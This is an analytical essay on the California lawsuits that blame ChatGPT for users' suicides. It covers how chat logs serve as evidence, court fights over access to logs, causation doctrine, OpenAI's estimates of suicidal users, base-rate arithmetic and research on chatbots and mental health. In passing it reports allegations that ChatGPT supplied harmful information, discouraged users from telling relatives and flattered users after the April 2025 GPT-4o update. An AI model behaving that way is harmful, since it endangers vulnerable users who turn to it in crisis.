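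If one side shows the jury part of a conversation, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets the other side introduce whatever else was said on the same subject. For example, if a family quotes only the chatbot's worst replies, OpenAI can show the jury its referrals to crisis lines. This should reduce the problem of selective quotation, which OpenAI raised again in February 2026 when it wrote that many circumstances are "often not reflected in the initial filings".

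Some logs are too long to read aloud. Astro Awani's *OpenAI berdepan saman baharu susulan kematian pengguna ChatGPT* reports that the suit over the death of Bowen Wan, 31, whose family blames ChatGPT's advice on epilepsy medication, draws on more than 270,000 logged messages. Experts will have to summarise a record of that size, and each side will attack how the other sampled it.

### Disputes over access

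OpenAI doesn't always provide a log when a bereaved family asks. According to Fortune (2025), the estate of Suzanne Adams alleges that the company declined to hand over the full history of her son Stein-Erik Soelberg's chats. Much of what the public knows about those chats comes from videos he posted. Because the account was his, her estate can't consent to its disclosure. That is a plausible reason for OpenAI to refuse an informal request, but a weak one for refusing a court, since Soelberg killed her.

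A judge can settle a dispute over chat logs quickly. In the harassment suit, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI in April 2026 to send the man's logs to the woman's lawyers within four days, even though he was alive and the account was his. She had asked for emergency protection, so families suing over a past death can't count on getting logs as quickly.

A federal ruling on 3 December may help them more. It concerns the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people and then herself in February 2026. Survivors, families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI. According to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026), OpenAI and Altman fought to keep all the shooter's logs secret. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley called their "blanket" request "particularly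 inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the messages. She ordered the logs released on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives.

Corley also found that OpenAI had failed to show that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This 1986 law generally prevents email and messaging services from disclosing the contents of users' messages, even when a party in a civil suit demands them. If other judges rule that it doesn't cover ChatGPT, OpenAI will lose one of its strongest grounds for withholding a log from someone who isn't the account holder. But OpenAI can still argue in other cases that the law applies, because Corley decided only that the company hadn't shown it in this one.

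The same approach in a suicide case would make most of a log public and hold back dangerous instructions. Some families would not want so much of the log released. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs asked Corley to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, and she refused because ChatGPT's replies to a self-described minor with mental health problems were a central issue. Detailed publicity about a suicide can also put other vulnerable people at risk, which gives a judge in San Francisco a reason to withhold more.

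OpenAI has also asked British Columbia's Supreme Court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner for documents about the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of people who attended Adam's memorial, along with photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called this harassment. OpenAI has since promised to seek only relevant information. Friends and relatives may well know what else was happening in Adam's life, but the company could have asked for their names without asking for the eulogies.

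### Logs compared with social media evidence

Lawyers in the social media cases rarely have anything like a chat log. A feed changes every time a child opens it, and most of its content comes from other people. A platform's records might show that a girl watched a video for 40 seconds, but not what she thought of it. In the K.G.M. trial, the plaintiff's lawyers relied on internal documents and Kaley's testimony.

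ChatGPT's logs show what a user typed and how the chatbot replied, which makes it much easier to prove what the product did to a particular person. The logs also give OpenAI far more material about that person's troubles than Meta had about Kaley's.

A log can still seem complete when it isn't. It doesn't record an argument at dinner, a night without sleep, a failed exam the user never mentioned or a conversation in another app. Investigators normally fill such gaps with a psychological autopsy, in which they interview relatives and friends and examine medical and school records. Hindsight can distort what relatives remember, because everyone interviewed knows the outcome. The user wrote the log beforehand, so it doesn't have that problem. The two kinds of evidence therefore work best together.

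### The substantial factor test

California's standard jury instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm. It must be more than "remote or trivial". The state's Supreme Court adopted this test for negligence cases in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991) because it thought jurors misunderstood the older term "proximate cause".

The jury usually still has to consider what would have happened without ChatGPT's replies. If Adam or Amaurie would have died anyway, the replies were not a substantial factor. An exception applies when two causes are each enough to produce the harm, but it fits suicide poorly because the causes of a suicide tend to work together.

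Suicidal crises often pass, and about nine in ten people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. If a safer chatbot had ended the conversation or reached a parent that night, it might have saved the person's life. OpenAI can't simply assume that the person would have died by suicide later anyway.

The most useful facts in a log are those that show a change or a missed chance to intervene.

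| Fact in the log | How it helps the family | How OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT supplied harmful information shortly before the death | The short interval makes a connection likely | The user already had the information or could easily have found it |
| ChatGPT discouraged the user from alerting a relative | Somebody might have intervened | The user might not have gone through with it |
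| The user's despair deepened as use increased | The chatbot may have made it worse | Despair may have driven the increase |
| Suicidal thoughts first appear months after the user began | ChatGPT may have contributed to them | The user may have concealed them before |

The evidence in the second row is probably the hardest for OpenAI to explain away when the user had proposed a specific step, as Adam did in late March. The evidence in the third row is the weakest unless outside evidence supports it.

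### When the person's own act comes last

California courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that relieves others of liability for the death. The leading case is *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a family blamed other people's threats and accusations for a man's suicide. The appeals court said that a negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental condition that left the person who died unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family has to prove only that this distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

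The rule may explain why Marquez-Garrett's side attributed every death in its petition to "AI-related delusional disorder". A delusion caused by ChatGPT would fit the exception for lost control, whereas pre-existing depression would not. But the logs show what looks like planning. Shamblin talked to ChatGPT for more than four hours on his last night, and Mathias allegedly arranged posts to appear after his death. These facts show how much warning ChatGPT received, but a defence lawyer will say that a person who plans is still in control. Psychiatrists could reply that someone can plan carefully while severely ill.

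The families can also argue that the old rule shouldn't apply when a safeguard exists to prevent suicide. A hospital that fails to protect a suicidal patient can't escape responsibility by blaming the patient. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to suicidal users, so it foresaw that some users would be at risk.

The hospital comparison is limited by *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), in which parents sued a church whose pastors had counselled their suicidal 24-year-old son. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because they lacked a hospital's control over its patients. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT has even less control than a pastor. The case is a serious obstacle to any claim that OpenAI only failed to get help. It is less of an obstacle where ChatGPT allegedly made things worse by supplying harmful information or discouraging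 a call for help, because *Nally* did not involve a claim about a dangerous product.

The aiding-suicide claim is another attempt to avoid the problem that a suicide can break the chain of causation. The Penal Code makes it a crime to help with a suicide, so the dead person's own act can't excuse the helper. If the families prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, they should also benefit from the more generous rule in *Tate* for intended harm. They would still have to prove that the violation contributed to the death. The claim therefore avoids the causation problem only if the families can prove intent, which is its weak point.

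### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal users

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI did not say how many people the 0.15% represents, but the Australian Psychological Society calculated 1.2 million, based on 800 million weekly users.

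The number is uncertain because the conversations are so rare. OpenAI explained in a footnote that software sensitive enough to find most of them will also flag harmless ones. If 0.1% of users were planning suicide and the software wrongly flagged one in 2,000 of the others, the estimate would be 0.15%, and a third of the people flagged would be false alarms. The software can also undercount, because some people hide their intentions.

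Even if OpenAI's figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether ChatGPT users are more suicidal than other people. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 4.6 million American adults, about 1.7%, made a suicide plan in 2024. OpenAI's figure is 0.15% of users in a week. Over a year, that would still be 0.15% if the same users were counted every week, but nearly 8% if they were different each week. The national figure falls between the two, so the rate among ChatGPT users could be higher or lower.

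The estimate is more useful as evidence of what OpenAI knew and could do. By October 2025, the company knew that a very large number of people were discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and it had software that could look for them. The Habibs can use this directly because their son died six months later. The Raines and Lacey would have to show that OpenAI could have made a similar estimate before the spring of 2025.

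OpenAI also asked clinicians to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o on 630 difficult replies about suicide and self-harm. They found that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable replies. But across all the mental health topics, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Qualified experts are therefore likely to disagree in front of a jury about borderline replies, but probably much less about the worst ones in these complaints.

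### How many users would die anyway

ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on them. According to a memorandum the families filed in the Superior Court of California, it had 67.7 million weekly users in the United States in August 2025. At a rate of 14 per 100,000 people a year, a group that size would have about 9,500 suicides annually.

The current rate is slightly higher. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026) gives 48,824 deaths in 2024, or 14.4 per 100,000. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* gives 13.7, but that rate is adjusted for age so that researchers can compare years and places. The unadjusted rate is better for estimating the number of deaths.

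| Rate applied to 67.7 million users | Per 100,000 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Whole US population | 14.4 | About 9,700 |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 13.2 | About 8,900 |
| People aged 25 to 34 | 17.2 | About 11,600 |

ChatGPT users differ from the general population. They are younger on average, and suicide rates also differ greatly by sex, at 23.2 per 100,000 men and 5.7 per 100,000 women. Income, health and loneliness could raise or lower the expected number of suicides among users. But any reasonable adjustment leaves thousands a year, compared with 33 coordinated suits, some of them filed by people who survived.

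A person's use of ChatGPT before dying by suicide is therefore almost no evidence that ChatGPT was responsible. Suicidal conversations in the account add less evidence than they might seem to, because people in crisis are more likely to write about it on any platform. The families need evidence that ChatGPT's replies made a difference.

The calculation doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either. If it raised its users' risk of suicide by 1%, almost 100 more people would die each year in the United States, and the increase would not be detectable in the national figures. Suicides fell by about 650 between 2022 and 2024, as ChatGPT spread. KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025 Following a Two-Year Decline* (2026) reports a rise of nearly 250 in 2025. We can't infer much about chatbots from either change. A 1% reduction in risk would be just as hard to detect, and ChatGPT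 could be preventing some deaths while contributing to others.

Even the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is hard to study this way. About 27 of these users would be expected to die on an average day, or a little over 100 in the four days before OpenAI had largely withdrawn the update. A 10% increase would be no larger than the ordinary variation between four-day periods.

Researchers would learn more by linking OpenAI's logs to death records and comparing suicidal users who received safe replies with similar users who received dangerous ones. This would seriously intrude on privacy, but researchers could do it under strict controls without seeing names.

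### Research on chatbots and suicide

Most studies so far have tested what chatbots say. In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (2025), McBain and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk group, but they did not meaningfully distinguish between more and less dangerous questions at the intermediate risk levels.

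The result supports OpenAI's claim that its basic safeguard works, but each test consisted of one question, so it could not detect the failures in longer conversations that the families allege.

Brewster and colleagues (2025) tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in crisis, some of them suicidal. General assistants such as ChatGPT responded appropriately in 83% of the conversations, and companion chatbots in only 22%. These results fit the Garcia case, which concerned a companion chatbot, better than the suits against OpenAI. The researchers ran only 75 conversations, and these were brief, so the percentages are rough.

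Research on what chatbots do to people is less developed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults use GPT-4o for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable by the end. The researchers assigned the kind of conversation at random but let people choose how long to spend, so lonely people may have used it more. Perlis and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 American adults and found that daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but a survey taken at one time can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first.

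Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use might have harmed them, some through delusions and some through suicidal thoughts. Clinicians don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the true number is probably higher. The records also included patients who found chatbots helpful.

Other studies give stronger evidence of benefit. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) compared 106 adults given access to Therabot, a chatbot designed by clinicians, with 104 on a waiting list. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, significantly more than in the waiting group. But staff monitored Therabot's messages and could step in, which is the kind of human oversight the families say ChatGPT lacked.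 The trial shows that a chatbot can help people, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o did.

In an earlier survey by Maples and colleagues (2024), 30 of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped them from considering suicide. The survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died. Still, it would be unreasonable to dismiss these accounts while accepting every family's account of harm. PolitiFact notes that many people see chatbots as an affordable alternative to counselling, and some of them have no other source of help. OpenAI can use this evidence when a jury weighs ChatGPT's risks against its benefits, although the families will answer that a safer ChatGPT would have the same benefits.

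Nobody has yet shown that chatbots raise the suicide rate. Plaintiffs had better evidence in suits over antidepressants. In 2004 the US Food and Drug Administration pooled 24 trials of these drugs in about 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those who took the drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those who took a placebo, and no participants died. A doubling of risk matters in court because it suggests that the drug is about as likely as not to have caused a given case among those who took it. In *Cooper v. Takeda Pharmaceuticals* (2015), a California appeals court let an expert rely on studies showing that kind of increase, and said he did not have to rule out every other conceivable cause.

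The chatbot plaintiffs will have to rely more on the individual record. The memorandum predicts that both sides will ask the judge to exclude the other's experts on causation under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), which lets California judges reject speculative opinions. An expert who relied only on the order of events would be vulnerable to exclusion. The judge would be much more likely to admit testimony from an expert who compared the chat log with medical records and interviews and explained why a particular reply mattered.

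The Wired profile quotes several experts, including Christine Moutier of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media and Martin Swanbrow Becker, who studies suicide among young adults at Florida State University. Their general comments can help explain how a chatbot might contribute to a suicide. But an expert would have to study Amaurie's messages, health and last weeks to form an opinion on whether ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, and then defend that opinion under cross-examination.

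### Suicide notes that name no trigger

Marquez-Garrett told Wired that suicide notes in AI cases rarely mention a trigger, such as a break-up or bullying. Marquez-Garrett has read many such notes, and the pattern may be real. If ChatGPT gradually led people toward suicide, one might expect their notes to give no obvious reason.

But the notes come from cases that reached one law firm. A family that finds a note about a break-up will probably blame the break-up, and is less likely to call a lawyer who sues AI companies. A lawyer choosing cases would also prefer those without a competing explanation. The pattern could therefore appear even if ChatGPT had no effect on what people write. Only about a quarter to a third of people who die by suicide leave a note, and those who do may not give their reasons.

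A log can also reveal a trigger. Austin Gordon, whose mother brought the *Gray* suit, told ChatGPT in 2025 that he still loved a woman he had recently broken up with, according to 404 Media. ChatGPT agreed that trying to get back together was a bad idea for the moment, and invited him to keep coming back to talk. OpenAI could cite the break-up as a cause of his death, his mother could cite the invitation, and a suicide note that mentioned neither would not resolve the dispute.

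The absence of a trigger is also weaker evidence than it sounds because suicides seldom have just one. The CDC report *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group* states, "There is no single cause of suicide." To test Marquez-Garrett's observation, researchers could give notes from coroners' files to people who don't know which of the dead used chatbots, ask them to record any trigger, and then compare chatbot users with non-users of the same age.
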